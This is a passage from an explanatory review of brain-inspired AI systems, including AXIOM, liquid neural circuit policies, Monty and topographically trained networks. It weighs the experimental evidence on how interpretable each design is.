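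AXIOM chooses an action by simulating possible futures. In the main experiments, it tried 512 sequences of 32 actions and ran each through the model three times. It scored them on predicted reward and on information gain, which is how much the agent would learn about the game's dynamics, and took the first action of the best sequence. A person can read the two parts of the score separately, as with risk and ambiguity for the robot at the door. But a single move depends on 49,152 simulated steps, too many to check with a calculator. An agent in *JAXbounce* (2026), a Pong-like benchmark for active inference, has the same problem because it passes through its generative model about 4.5 million times in a trial of 150 steps.

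### Adding and merging components

AXIOM starts with few components and adds more when its existing ones predict badly. For each new data point y, it computes how well every component c accounts for it:

ℓ(c) = E[ln p(y | c)]

The average, E, runs over AXIOM's uncertainty about the component's parameters. AXIOM then compares the best of these scores with a threshold:

τ = ln p₀(y) + ln α

Here p₀(y) is the probability density that an empty component would assign to the point, and α is a setting that controls how readily the model adds components. If p₀(y) is 0.02 and α is 0.1, τ is ln 0.002, or about −6.2. A point whose best existing component scores −5 joins that component. If the best score is −7, AXIOM creates a new component, unless it already has the maximum number.

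This lets AXIOM learn from a single event, but it also produces redundant components. If the player misses the ball once on the left and once on the right, AXIOM may store the misses as two unrelated facts. It therefore tries merging pairs of components in the recurrent model every 500 frames, and keeps a merger if the model then predicts the reward and the next rule at least as well as before. Several records of missed balls can become one component that covers the bottom of the screen, including places where the player has never missed. Without merging, AXIOM's average score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, two games in which the player moves freely around the screen.

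Heins and colleagues also present merging as an aid to interpretability. Their plot shows the number of components falling sharply during training on Explode, and they conclude that this simplification reveals the minimal set of dynamics the agent needs and makes its decisions transparent. Both conclusions go too far. AXIOM tests a selection of pairs one after another, so it can miss a smaller model. It also judges mergers on data generated by its own model, which cannot expose a mistake already in the model. A shorter list of components is probably easier to read, but the plot shows only the number of components, not how transparent the agent's decisions are.

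### Ten simple games

The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games that they had designed with help from a large language model and that people can learn within minutes. AXIOM and two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, played each game for 10,000 steps, in ten runs with different random seeds. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game first. AXIOM had 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

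The scores below are average total rewards, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt: collect items and avoid obstacles | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Explode: catch falling bombs | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Impact: break a wall of bricks | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
| Jump: jump over obstacles | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |
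| Drive: avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Cross: cross a busy road | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six of the ten games and tied for the highest in two. It came last in Drive and Cross, although the researchers write that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game. Its main advantage was that it learned faster. BBF matched AXIOM's level in Hunt, but needed up to 100,000 steps to do so.

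These are good results for a model with no neural networks, and they suggest that an explicit model need not perform worse. However, the games suit AXIOM unusually well. They consist of single-coloured shapes that follow smooth paths and only occasionally affect one another, which matches AXIOM's built-in assumptions. When the researchers added more built-in knowledge by manually setting the distance at which objects interact, AXIOM's scores rose to −22 in Drive and −18 in Cross, ahead of both rivals, but this setting has to suit each game.

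### What people could read and repair

The first evidence for interpretability is two plots from the game Impact. One shows the paths that AXIOM predicts for the objects over the next 32 steps. The other shows the recurrent model's components at their positions on the screen, colored green where AXIOM predicts a reward and red where it predicts a punishment. A red patch appears at the bottom, where the player loses the ball. Anyone who knows the game can see from this patch that AXIOM has learned that losing the ball is punished, without further analysis of the model.

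Similar plots for Cross are more informative because they helped explain a failure. The player scores by reaching the far side of an eight-lane road and loses a point for each collision. Collisions are informative at first, so an agent that seeks information keeps running into cars. With information gain switched off, AXIOM's average score rose from −68 to −7 because the agent hit the nearest cars a few times and then stopped trying to cross. The plot shows components for those early collisions and little beyond them. A recording of the game would also have shown that the player had stopped trying, but not the reason, which was that the model predicted only punishment from moving forward.

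In one test, the researchers changed the colours of all the objects and the background after 5,000 steps. AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new types, and its score dropped until it had relearned how they behaved. In Explode, it also assigned the bomber, now yellow, to the type that had previously stood for the player, so labelling that type "player" was no longer accurate.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, but made the identity model ignore the three colour numbers and use only width and height. In Explode, AXIOM now recognised the old types by their shapes, and the colour change no longer hurt its score. The fix had no effect in Hunt or Fruits, as anyone who understood the identity model could have predicted, because good and bad objects in those games can have the same shape.

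The repair is better evidence than the plots because it shows that people can use AXIOM's structure to change its behaviour predictably. In a neural network, they would first have to find where and how the network represents colour. But the people who made the repair had built AXIOM, had changed the colours themselves and knew exactly when to step in, so they did not have to diagnose anything. BBF seemed not to need a repair, perhaps because it had not learned enough by step 5,000 for the colour change to matter.

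Heins and colleagues do not report testing whether other people could predict or correct the agent. Experimenters could test prediction by showing some participants the plots and others only recordings of play, then asking both groups where the paddle would move next. To test correction, they could change the colours without telling participants and ask them to find the fault.

### Where the names come from

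AXIOM can learn a model in readable terms because its designers fixed the terms in advance. If x is the list of ten numbers for an object, AXIOM compares the object with the pixels by using two matrices:

A = [I₅ 0], B = [0 I₂]

Multiplying x by A copies its first five numbers (position and colour), and multiplying it by B copies its last two (width and height). Learning cannot change either matrix, so AXIOM always compares the third number with the red value of the pixels, and that number represents redness in every game. This ties the name "redness" to its meaning more firmly than in the door robot, where "open" was only a word attached to a row of a table.

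The types, rules and components that AXIOM learns have numbers instead of names, so a person would have to inspect rule 41, for example, to find that it describes a ball in free flight. Researchers do much the same when they label the neurons of an ordinary network. The job should be easier with AXIOM, because its rules are about positions and velocities and each component describes a situation with a short list of named properties. Learning did not make the model opaque, but it learned only combinations of variables that people had already chosen and named.

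The researchers say the main limitation of their work is that they engineered AXIOM's core assumptions instead of having the program discover them. They hope that future versions will infer such assumptions from data, which should allow them to handle Atari games or Minecraft. But this could remove what makes AXIOM readable. If a program learned its own version of matrix A, the third number might become a mixture of redness and height, and its states would be as hard to name as a neural-network agent's. Even with the matrices fixed, realistic images would be a problem, because a face or a tree is not a blob of one colour.

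Built-in structure also has defenders. VERSES AI, the company behind AXIOM, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praising the company's willingness to put "innate structure" in its models. For interpretability, Marcus's side of the argument looks stronger, because the engineered parts of AXIOM are the ones with reliable names.

The structure is loosely connected to biology. Heins and colleagues based it on research in developmental psychology suggesting that people rely on core assumptions about objects, such as that they move smoothly unless something interferes. AXIOM therefore resembles human thinking in style, but its units, wiring and learning rule don't resemble the brain's. As with the door robot, however, an engineer could have chosen the same variables without knowing any psychology.

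### Work after AXIOM

In a newsletter at the end of 2025, VERSES AI (2025) credited AXIOM with helping it build a product for a financial customer, and listed a robotics system that works without prior training. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* reports that the company was also applying its technology to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, and lists transparency among the benefits for clients. The newsletter reports benchmark results and sales progress, but no measurement of whether customers could understand or predict the systems.

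VERSES AI (2026) announced in February that both its founders had resigned, and in June that it intended to stop all AI research and development. The researchers had published the code for AXIOM and its ten games, so other groups can still run the missing tests with people.

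## Liquid networks and wiring copied from a worm

People can read parts of the door robot and of AXIOM because designers chose and named the variables. Liquid networks have no named internal variables, and their builders rely instead on a more literal resemblance to nervous systems. The neurons follow an equation from cell biology, and the wiring imitates that of the worm *C. elegans*. Such a network may have only a dozen or two neurons, arranged in layers, so a person might be able to learn what each one does.

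A liquid network is a recurrent network (one that carries its state forward from moment to moment) that runs in continuous time and whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on the input. A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a small liquid network with sparse, layered wiring modelled on the worm's. If an NCP is readable, the reason could be its dynamics, its wiring or its small size.

### A worm's reflex as a robot controller

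The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 8,000 synapses. If someone taps its dish, it moves forward or backward. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of the circuit behind this reflex to control robots. In the worm, touch-sensing neurons at the back of the body (PLM and PVD) and at the front (ALM and AVM) connect to the interneurons AVD, PVC, AVA and AVB, which also connect to one another. Motor neurons then move the worm.

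The researchers kept the wiring, which had 28 synapses among 11 neurons, and connected it to a robot's sensors and motors. They trained the circuit by random search, changing its parameters slightly and keeping a change if the robot did better. The circuit learned to balance a pole, drive an underpowered car up a hill, run in a simulated two-legged body called the half-cheetah, and park a real rover.

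The worm-based circuit also did better than circuits with the same number of neurons and synapses connected at random. The average scores were 866 against 138 for the pole, 92 against 54 for the car and 2,891 against 1,743 for running, although they varied a lot between attempts. The worm's wiring therefore seems to suit control tasks, but these scores don't measure readability. They also don't show whether the details of the wiring matter, because the random circuits lacked the worm circuit's layers. A layered circuit of the engineers' own design would have been a closer comparison.

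The evidence that the network was readable came from the parking task. AVA was highly active when the rover turned right, and AVB when it turned left. But the researchers had connected AVA to the motor neuron for right turns and AVB to the one for left turns, so much of this pattern resulted from their choices. In the worm, the same circuit moves the body forward or backward, so the neurons did not keep their original roles when the wiring was copied.

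Hasani and colleagues also measured how each neuron's activity related to that of a motor neuron. They plotted one against the other over time and counted how often the curve sloped up or down. They called the neuron a positive contributor if the curve mostly sloped up and a negative one if it mostly sloped down. For right turns, AVM, AVD and AVA were positive, PVD, PLM and PVC were negative, and AVB and DVA switched between the two. The method is a useful summary, but it shows only that the neurons' activity changed together. Activity in two neurons can rise together because both receive the same signal, and ruling that out would require switching one of them off.

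### Four layers with few connections

Later NCPs keep the general order of the worm's circuits without copying any particular one:

- Sensory neurons take in the inputs.
- Interneurons combine signals from several sensory neurons.
- Command neurons receive signals from the interneurons and also connect to one another, which gives the layer feedback loops.
- Motor neurons turn the command neurons' activity into outputs, such as a steering angle.

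In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a small NCP to balance a pendulum. It has three sensory neurons, ten interneurons, four command neurons and one motor neuron. Each sensory neuron connects to four interneurons, and each interneuron connects to three command neurons. The command neurons have two connections among themselves and three to the motor neuron. In total, the network has 47 of the 90 connections that this layout allows.

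This arrangement could make the network easier to interpret because there are fewer connections to trace, and everything that affects the output has to pass through a handful of command neurons. A network with wiring that wasn't copied from a worm could have the same advantages.

### Neurons that change speed

The other half of the design is the neuron itself. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, describe how its state x changes with time:

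dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

Each term has a counterpart in a biological neuron that does not spike:

- x is the neuron's state, like the voltage across a cell's membrane.
- I is the input from outside the network.
- τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly x leaks back to zero when there is no input.
- f is a small neural network that combines the input with the states of connected neurons. It corresponds to how strongly the synapses are acting on the cell.
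- A is the level towards which active synapses pull the neuron, known in biology as the reversal potential.

The equation comes from a simpler one, dx/dt = −x/τ + S, where S is the total current from the synapses. Setting S = f × (A − x) makes this current weaker as x approaches A. Hasani and colleagues call the result "loosely inspired by biology". They train it by backpropagation through time, the standard training method for neural networks applied to sequences, so the learning rule does not share the resemblance to biology.

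A rearrangement, close to the form in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026), makes the behaviour easier to see:

τ_sys × dx/dt = x* − x, where τ_sys = τ / (1 + τf) and x* = τ_sys × f × A

At every moment, x is moving towards a target x* at a speed set by τ_sys. Both depend on f, so the input changes where the neuron is heading and how fast it gets there. Suppose that τ is 1 second and A is 1:

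| Input | f | Time constant τ_sys | Target x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.8 seconds | 0.2 |
| Strong | 4 | 0.2 seconds | 0.8 |

The strong input raises the target fourfold and makes the neuron respond four times as fast. In an ordinary continuous-time network, τ would stay at 1 second for both inputs.

Hasani and colleagues proved that x stays within limits set by zero and A however large the inputs become, and that τ_sys never exceeds τ. But different inputs can produce the same value of x. If x starts at zero, it reaches 0.19 about 0.05 seconds after the strong input begins, or 2.4 seconds after the weak one begins, so someone who sees only the value 0.19 cannot tell which input produced it. Any neuron with memory has this problem to some extent, but a changing speed makes it harder to infer the input from x. The equation also doesn't give x a meaning such as "the car is too far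 to the right".

### The closed-form version

A computer has to solve the liquid equation in many small steps, which is slow. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, looked for a formula that gives x at any time t directly. For one neuron with one input and no connection to itself, they derived this approximation:

x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A) e^(−[1/τ + f(I)]t) f(−I) + A

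Here x₀ is the starting state. The exponential shrinks toward zero with time, leaving A, so in the example above the formula would settle at 1 under the strong input, whereas the original equation settles at 0.8.

The exponential also vanishes so quickly that it makes larger networks hard to train. The researchers replaced it with a sigmoid, a smoother function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then replaced the fixed quantities with neural networks. The result is the closed-form continuous-time network, or CfC:

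x(t) = σ(−f t) × g + [1 − σ(−f t)] × h

In this formula σ is the sigmoid, and f, g and h are neural networks that share their first layers. The neuron's state is a blend of g and h, and f controls how the blend changes over time. If f is 1 and t is 2, σ(−2) is about 0.12, so the state is 12% g and 88% h.

These models train and run between ten and 100,000 times faster than versions that need step-by-step solving, but their connection to biology is looser. In the original equation, A was a single number for each neuron, with a physical interpretation. Its replacement, h, is the output of a neural network that depends on the input and on the other neurons' states, so a reader has another network to explain. The blending of g and h resembles the gates long used in ordinary recurrent networks.

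### A car steered by 19 neurons

The best-known NCP kept a car in its lane. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a trained version with 19 control neurons and 253 synapses, which connect 32 input features to the steering. Connecting every feature to every neuron, and every neuron to every neuron including itself, would take 969 synapses. The news site Synced (2020) reports that the controller was 970 times sparser than that of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network.

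The 32 features come from a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, rather than from named sensors. The network converts each camera frame into 32 numbers. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from one of the institutes involved, reports that the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Even if every synapse in the controller had ten parameters, the synapses would account for only about 2,500 of these, so nearly all the parameters are in the convolutional network. Someone who understood all 19 neurons would know how the system turns 32 unnamed numbers into a steering angle, but not how it finds the road in a picture, which is arguably the harder part of the task.

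The researchers offered two main kinds of evidence that people could interpret the system. Attention maps showed that the kerb and the horizon were the parts of the camera image that influenced it most. They also plotted the activity of single cells while the car was driving. In the press release, Hasani concludes that people can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this is impossible in larger deep-learning models.

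The attention maps are reassuring because they highlight the kerb and the horizon, where a driver should be looking. But they describe the whole system, including the convolutional network, and researchers can make similar maps for any image network. They also show where the relevant information is, but not what the system does with it. The plots of single cells are more specific to NCPs, but a cell that is active on left-hand bends might be causing the turn, responding to it or doing neither.

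*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compares the NCP with an LSTM by plotting the activity of 13 NCP cells and 64 LSTM cells against the steering output. Thirteen plots are quicker to look through than 64, but an LSTM with 13 cells would have the same advantage. Hasani's contrast with larger models has also weakened since 2020, now that researchers can describe many individual neurons in language models.

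### Decision trees fitted to neurons

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using networks with similar numbers of neurons. Two of the five researchers, Hasani and Daniela Rus, had also worked on the driving study. They trained six kinds of network to balance a pendulum, make the half-cheetah run and steer a simulated car from camera images. Besides the NCP, these were a fully connected network without memory, a GRU and an LSTM (both standard recurrent networks), an ODE-RNN (a continuous-time network without liquid neurons) and a CfC without the NCP's sparse wiring.

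For each trained network, the researchers took these steps:

1. They recorded each neuron's activity together with the true state of the world, such as the pendulum's angle and speed.
2. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicted its activity from that state.
3. They treated every route through the tree as a strategy and wrote it as a list of conditions.
4. They trained a second tree to infer the route from the neuron's activity alone, since a robot in use may not have access to the true state.

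The decision tree for one command neuron in the pendulum NCP has a single split, on whether the angular velocity is above 0.33. Another neuron's tree has five paths, one of which requires an angular velocity above 0.44 and an angle of −1.31 or less.

The researchers measured an explanation's size by counting its routes, the conditions in each route, and the new concepts it introduced, such as angle or speed. They took these measures from an earlier study in which larger explanations slowed human readers down and satisfied them less.

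They also measured how disentangled the neurons were, meaning how cleanly each one corresponded to a strategy. One score, variance, is the spread of a neuron's activity within a single strategy. Another, modularity, is high if each neuron carries information about only one strategy, which makes it roughly the opposite of polysemanticity. The third is the mutual information gap. Apart from a correction for strategies that overlap, its formula is:

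gap = (1/K) Σ (I_best − I_second) / H

For each of the K strategies, I_best is the information that the most informative neuron carries about the strategy, I_second is the information that the second most informative neuron carries, and H is the strategy's entropy. If the two neurons carry 0.6 and 0.2 bits about a strategy with an entropy of 1 bit, the gap is 0.4. A large gap means that there is one obvious neuron to look at to learn about the strategy.

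The results for new concepts (fewer is better) and for the gap (larger is better) were as follows:

| Network | Concepts: pendulum | Concepts: running | Concepts: driving | Gap: pendulum | Gap: running | Gap: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.65 | 4.02 | 2.88 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| GRU | 1.65 | 3.94 | 1.75 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LSTM | 1.90 | 3.92 | 2.38 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
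| ODE-RNN | 1.80 | 4.16 | 2.75 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CfC | 1.50 | 4.20 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| NCP | 1.30 | 2.72 | 1.88 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The NCP's clearest advantage was in the running task. Its explanations used 2.72 new concepts on average, versus 3.92 to 4.20 for the others, and its trees contained 81 rules in total, versus 148 to 171. It also had the highest average reward, so its explanations were simpler without a loss in performance. In the pendulum task, the differences in the number of concepts were small relative to the variation between runs.

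The results for driving, the task for which NCPs are best known, were less favourable to the NCP. The GRU had simpler explanations on all three measures, with fewer routes (3.88 against 4.12), slightly fewer conditions per route (1.94 against 2.00) and fewer concepts. It drove slightly less well, covering 92% of the driving course without a crash, while the NCP covered all of it. The NCP's information gap was twice that of the next-best network, but the LSTM and the GRU both had higher modularity. Wang and colleagues reasonably call the NCP comparable with the best on the measures where it did not rank first, but this means that a standard network without worm-like wiring can produce explanations just as short.

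The choice of disentanglement measure matters too. Networks with larger information gaps tended to have simpler explanations, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.77 across the tasks. For modularity, which measures how close neurons come to having only one job each, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.31. Many interpretability researchers want neurons like this, but modularity was a poor guide to how simple the explanations would be.

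### Wiring or dynamics?

The CfC is the most informative comparison because it has a form of liquid dynamics without the worm-like wiring. It did poorly in the running and driving tasks, where its explanations needed more concepts than any other network's and its information gap was smaller than the ordinary GRU's. This suggests that the wiring contributes more to readability than the dynamics do.

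The experiment does not settle the question, because the CfC's neurons follow a different formula from the original liquid ones. A cleaner test would compare liquid and GRU neurons, each with dense and NCP wiring, in networks of the same size. If the GRU network with NCP wiring were as readable as the liquid one, the liquid equation would be unnecessary for readability. Another network with the NCP's layers and number of connections, but an engineer's choice of which neurons to connect, could test whether the worm contributes anything beyond the idea of sparse wiring.

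Wang and colleagues compared the NCP's command neurons with the last layer before the output in the fully connected network and with the recurrent state in the remaining networks. To make the comparison fairer, they added a layer the size of the NCP's interneuron layer to the other networks. But that layer has no memory of its own, unlike the NCP's liquid interneurons. In the running task, the NCP could store information in 20 interneurons that the comparison left out, which may have made its ten command neurons look simpler.

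### How good the explanations are

Some of the trees were useful. In the running NCP, one command neuron followed the phases of the normal stride, while another responded to problems, so an engineer could monitor it for warnings. The second neuron's tree had one branch for the foot touching down too early and another for the body flipping forward. When the early-touchdown branch was active, the reward for forward movement at the next step averaged 5.4, compared with 6.2 otherwise. When the flipping branch was active, the reward was higher at first (7.1 compared with 5.4) but lower three steps later (5.0 compared with 6.7), as one would expect if the robot lurched forward and then landed badly.

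The researchers also used the trees to guess which neurons they could remove from a driving NCP without impairing its driving. Two of the eight neurons depended mostly on the car's speed, which is of little use for staying in a lane, and the tree for a third had no splits. Removing any one of these three left the car covering at least 97% of the route, whereas removing any of the other five cut this to between 3% and 29%. These results matched the guesses and, unlike the plots of activity from the parking and driving studies, came from intervening on the network.

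It also exposes a weakness in the scoring. A neuron that responds to nothing on the list of world states gets the shortest possible explanation, so an idle neuron can make a network look more readable. The same could happen if a neuron responds to something the researchers left off the list. Short explanations are useful only if they are accurate, and these often were not. In running, when the second tree inferred a route from the NCP's neurons, only 59% of the conditions on that route were true at the time, compared with 48% to 53% for the rivals.

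To score disentanglement, Wang and colleagues needed a list of the robots' strategies. No agreed list exists, so they used the routes through the trees, which they had fitted to the same neurons they were scoring. Explanation size also comes from these trees, so its correlation with disentanglement is weaker evidence than it would be with an independent list. Changing the trees' settings made little difference, at least for the pendulum, where the NCP had the largest information gap under four of five settings.

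As in Lechner's system, the trees for driving covered only the controller. They left out the convolutional network, which had about 104,000 parameters, judging by the layer sizes Wang and colleagues list, and passed 1,280 unnamed numbers to the controller. The trees relate neurons directly to facts such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so they can show that a neuron tracks that distance but not how the network worked it out from the image.

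### A small test with people

The paper's appendix reports a trial with ten people. They saw the image from the robot's camera and the conditions extracted from its neurons, then picked which of two steering angles the robot would take. The incorrect angle always pointed in the opposite direction to the correct one. They could also answer that they did not know, and could mark an explanation as unhelpful.

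Participants were right 65% of the time with NCP explanations and 60% of the time with explanations from the other networks, with standard deviations of about 6 percentage points. This is slight evidence in favour of NCPs. Wang and colleagues infer that the explanations were useful because both figures were above 50%, but people who can see the road may be able to guess which way a car will steer without any explanation. The paper describes no condition in which participants saw only the image, so the trial doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

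People's opinions of the two kinds of explanation differed more than their accuracy with them did. They accepted 97% of the NCP explanations as helpful, compared with 81% of the others. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had found that ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation improved predictions, and the same may be true here. Wang and colleagues describe the trial as minimal and call for a more rigorous one.

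### Beyond ten neurons

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a Decision Transformer, a larger network of the type behind language models, on the running task. Its neurons scored slightly better than the NCP's for variance (0.007 against 0.011) and modularity (0.981 against 0.979), but worse for the information gap (0.167 against 0.216). So a network without worm-like wiring can have neurons that are tidy in some respects. But the researchers had to interpret 128 neurons instead of ten, which produced so many routes that they summarised the activity in ten combined variables before extracting strategies. The NCP's small size may help a human reader more than the tidiness of its neurons does.

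Other researchers have since compared liquid networks with ordinary ones on different grounds. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) compares them on those three qualities, and *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* covers robustness, efficiency and clinical use. Liquid AI, a company that grew out of the original research, has moved to much larger models. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes the company's LFM2 family, which has 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, as "liquid-inspired". The evidence from controllers with 4 to 19 neurons does not carry over to models of that size, because nobody could plot every cell and look for its function.

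## Cortical models: columns, maps and modules

Hasani's group copied the worm's reflex circuit neuron by neuron, but the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, is much too large for that, so AI researchers have borrowed its organisation instead. Much of the cortex consists of similar vertical units called columns, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, forming maps, and different regions have different jobs. In an AI system, columns might give people complete models of objects to inspect, maps might show them where in the network to look, and regions might let them name parts of the network reliably.

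### Columns that store objects

The Thousand Brains Project, which began at the company Numenta, builds AI on a theory that each cortical column learns whole objects by tracking how a sensor moves over them. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the project's first program, Monty. Monty's version of a column is a learning module, which receives data from one small patch at a time, like a fingertip exploring a mug. The module stores the data as features at locations in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object.

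Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, write the stored model of an object as a list of points:

M = {(xᵢ, Rᵢ, nᵢ)}

Here xᵢ is a location on the object, Rᵢ is the orientation of the surface there, and nᵢ holds other features, such as colour and curvature. Because the coordinates are measured relative to the object, the mug's handle keeps the same location in the list when someone turns the mug.

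To recognise an object, the module also keeps a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of an object, its orientation, the sensor's location on it, and a score for the evidence so far. After every movement, the module updates the location in each hypothesis and compares the new reading with the stored points nearby. A surface orientation that doesn't match lowers the score, but a feature such as colour can only raise it. Monty stops when the best hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin.

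Suppose "mug" has a score of 12 and "soup can" has 11. The module lines up the two stored models and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can, which will be on the handle. It sends the sensor there. If the sensor finds a handle, the mug's score rises and the can's falls. An observer can see the leading hypothesis, its closest rival and the reason for the movement.

Several modules can also vote. If one sensor is on the rim of a mug and another is on the handle, the first module's vote contains "mug" and the place on the mug where the second sensor should be. The second module then raises the scores of its hypotheses that put its sensor near that place. A vote doesn't include the features that led to it, so a reader has to look inside a module to learn why it voted for "mug".

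### What people can read in Monty

Anyone can plot the points Monty has stored for a mug and see a mug. Leadholm and colleagues also plot the evidence scores on the stored models of three objects while Monty explores a mug, and the scores on the two wrong objects fall quickly. Both plots show the numbers Monty uses in a readable form, as the tables did for the door robot.

The scoring rule supports predictions too. It implies that Monty should rely mostly on shape, but that a false colour could still mislead it, because a blue reading adds evidence for objects that really are blue. The results for 77 simulated household objects fit this:

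| Condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface blue | 73.1% |

These figures measure how well Monty recognises objects, not how well people can predict its behaviour. An experimenter could measure the latter by deleting the points on the mug's handle and asking people which objects Monty will now confuse with the mug.

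Monty's builders don't credit its readability to biology. Clay and colleagues write that many components are "deliberately *not* biologically constrained", partly so that people can visualise, debug and understand the system. The lists of points are one example. They say they may later replace such parts with neural components that are more powerful but "more inscrutable". Leadholm and colleagues compare the hypotheses to particle filters, an existing engineering method that robots use to work out where they are. The names are reliable because the researchers gave Monty each object's name and orientation during training.

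In 2017 the company Vicarious, whose co-founder Dileep George had also co-founded Numenta, published an earlier cortical model with similar strengths. This recursive cortical network read the distorted letters in CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out bots. It built letters from a hierarchy of contour fragments, used sideways connections to keep neighbouring fragments aligned, and represented surfaces separately from contours. Unlike Monty, it took in the whole image at once. It searched for the set of letters that best accounted for the image, so its answer included an outline of each letter that a person could compare with the picture. It solved about two-thirds of the reCAPTCHA tests it attempted. The main results concerned accuracy and how few training examples it needed, so here too nobody had tested the outlines on readers.

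### A penalty on long connections

Long connections cost a brain energy, space and time, which may be why neurons with related jobs sit close together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added a similar pressure to the training of artificial networks. They gave every neuron a position and, apart from a small term for the neurons' biases, minimised this quantity:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ d |w|

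The sum covers all connections, d is a connection's length, w is its weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum over a distance of 4, but only 0.5 over a distance of 1. If all connections had the same length, the penalty would be L1 regularisation, a standard way to make networks sparse that has nothing to do with the brain.

The method, called brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. Each neuron keeps its connections, so a swap changes the network's layout but not what it computes.

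Liu and colleagues trained one network on two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Most losses in performance were small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, though the error on one formula rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, and its diagram showed three modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority, but if one of three reliable voters were removed, the other two would still get the right answer. Each module therefore probably supplies something the others lack. The evidence of how the modules worked together came from removing them, since the diagram showed only how many there were.

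Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT helps researchers find circuits, the small parts of a network that do a particular job. To find a circuit for detecting circles, Nainani ran a digit-recognition network on an 8 and a 3, copied single activations from the first run into the second, and kept the neurons that did most to restore the output for the 8. The table shows how far each circuit's output was from the whole network's (lower is better):

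| Training | Detecting circles | Detecting straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense network | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| L1 regularisation only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| L1 with the length penalty | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| BIMT (L1, length penalty and swaps) | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Plain L1 regularisation achieved 86% of BIMT's improvement over the dense network for circles and 99% for lines. The circle circuits had similar accuracy, at 97.04% with BIMT and 96.08% with L1 alone. The brain-like layout may have helped a little with circles, but most of the gain came from having fewer connections. Having fewer connections may also explain much of the NCP's advantage.

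### Maps in language and image models

Topographic models place a network's units on a grid and train neighbours to behave alike. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, did this with a small language model, putting the units of each layer on a grid of 28 by 28. They added a spatial term to the usual training objective:

SL = ½ [1 − corr(r, d)]

For each pair of units, r is the correlation between their activations and d is the inverse of the distance between them. The term is zero when the closest units are also the most alike, and 0.5 when distance and similarity are unrelated.

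TopoLM developed patches of units that preferred verbs and patches that preferred nouns. Its clustering score on Moran's I, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model without the spatial term and 0.96 for recordings from human cortex. TopoLM did worse than the non-spatial model on a test of grammar (0.71 against 0.76) but better on a set of general language tasks (0.68 against 0.65). It was also slightly worse at predicting brain activity (0.78 against 0.80), despite its more brain-like layout.

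Brain scanners blur together the activity of many neurons. When Rathi and colleagues simulated this blurring, TopoLM's clustering score rose to 0.81, and the ordinary model's also rose, to 0.60. A map can therefore look orderly partly because of the measurement method.

*Topoformer* (2025), a paper on another topographic language model, calls the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than ordinary networks because of its spatial organisation. Rathi and colleagues also tested a version of that model. Its map of noun and verb preferences scored 0.66 for clustering before any blurring, but only about 11% of its units distinguished nouns from verbs to a statistically significant degree, so labelling its patches "noun" and "verb" would mostly have meant labelling noise.

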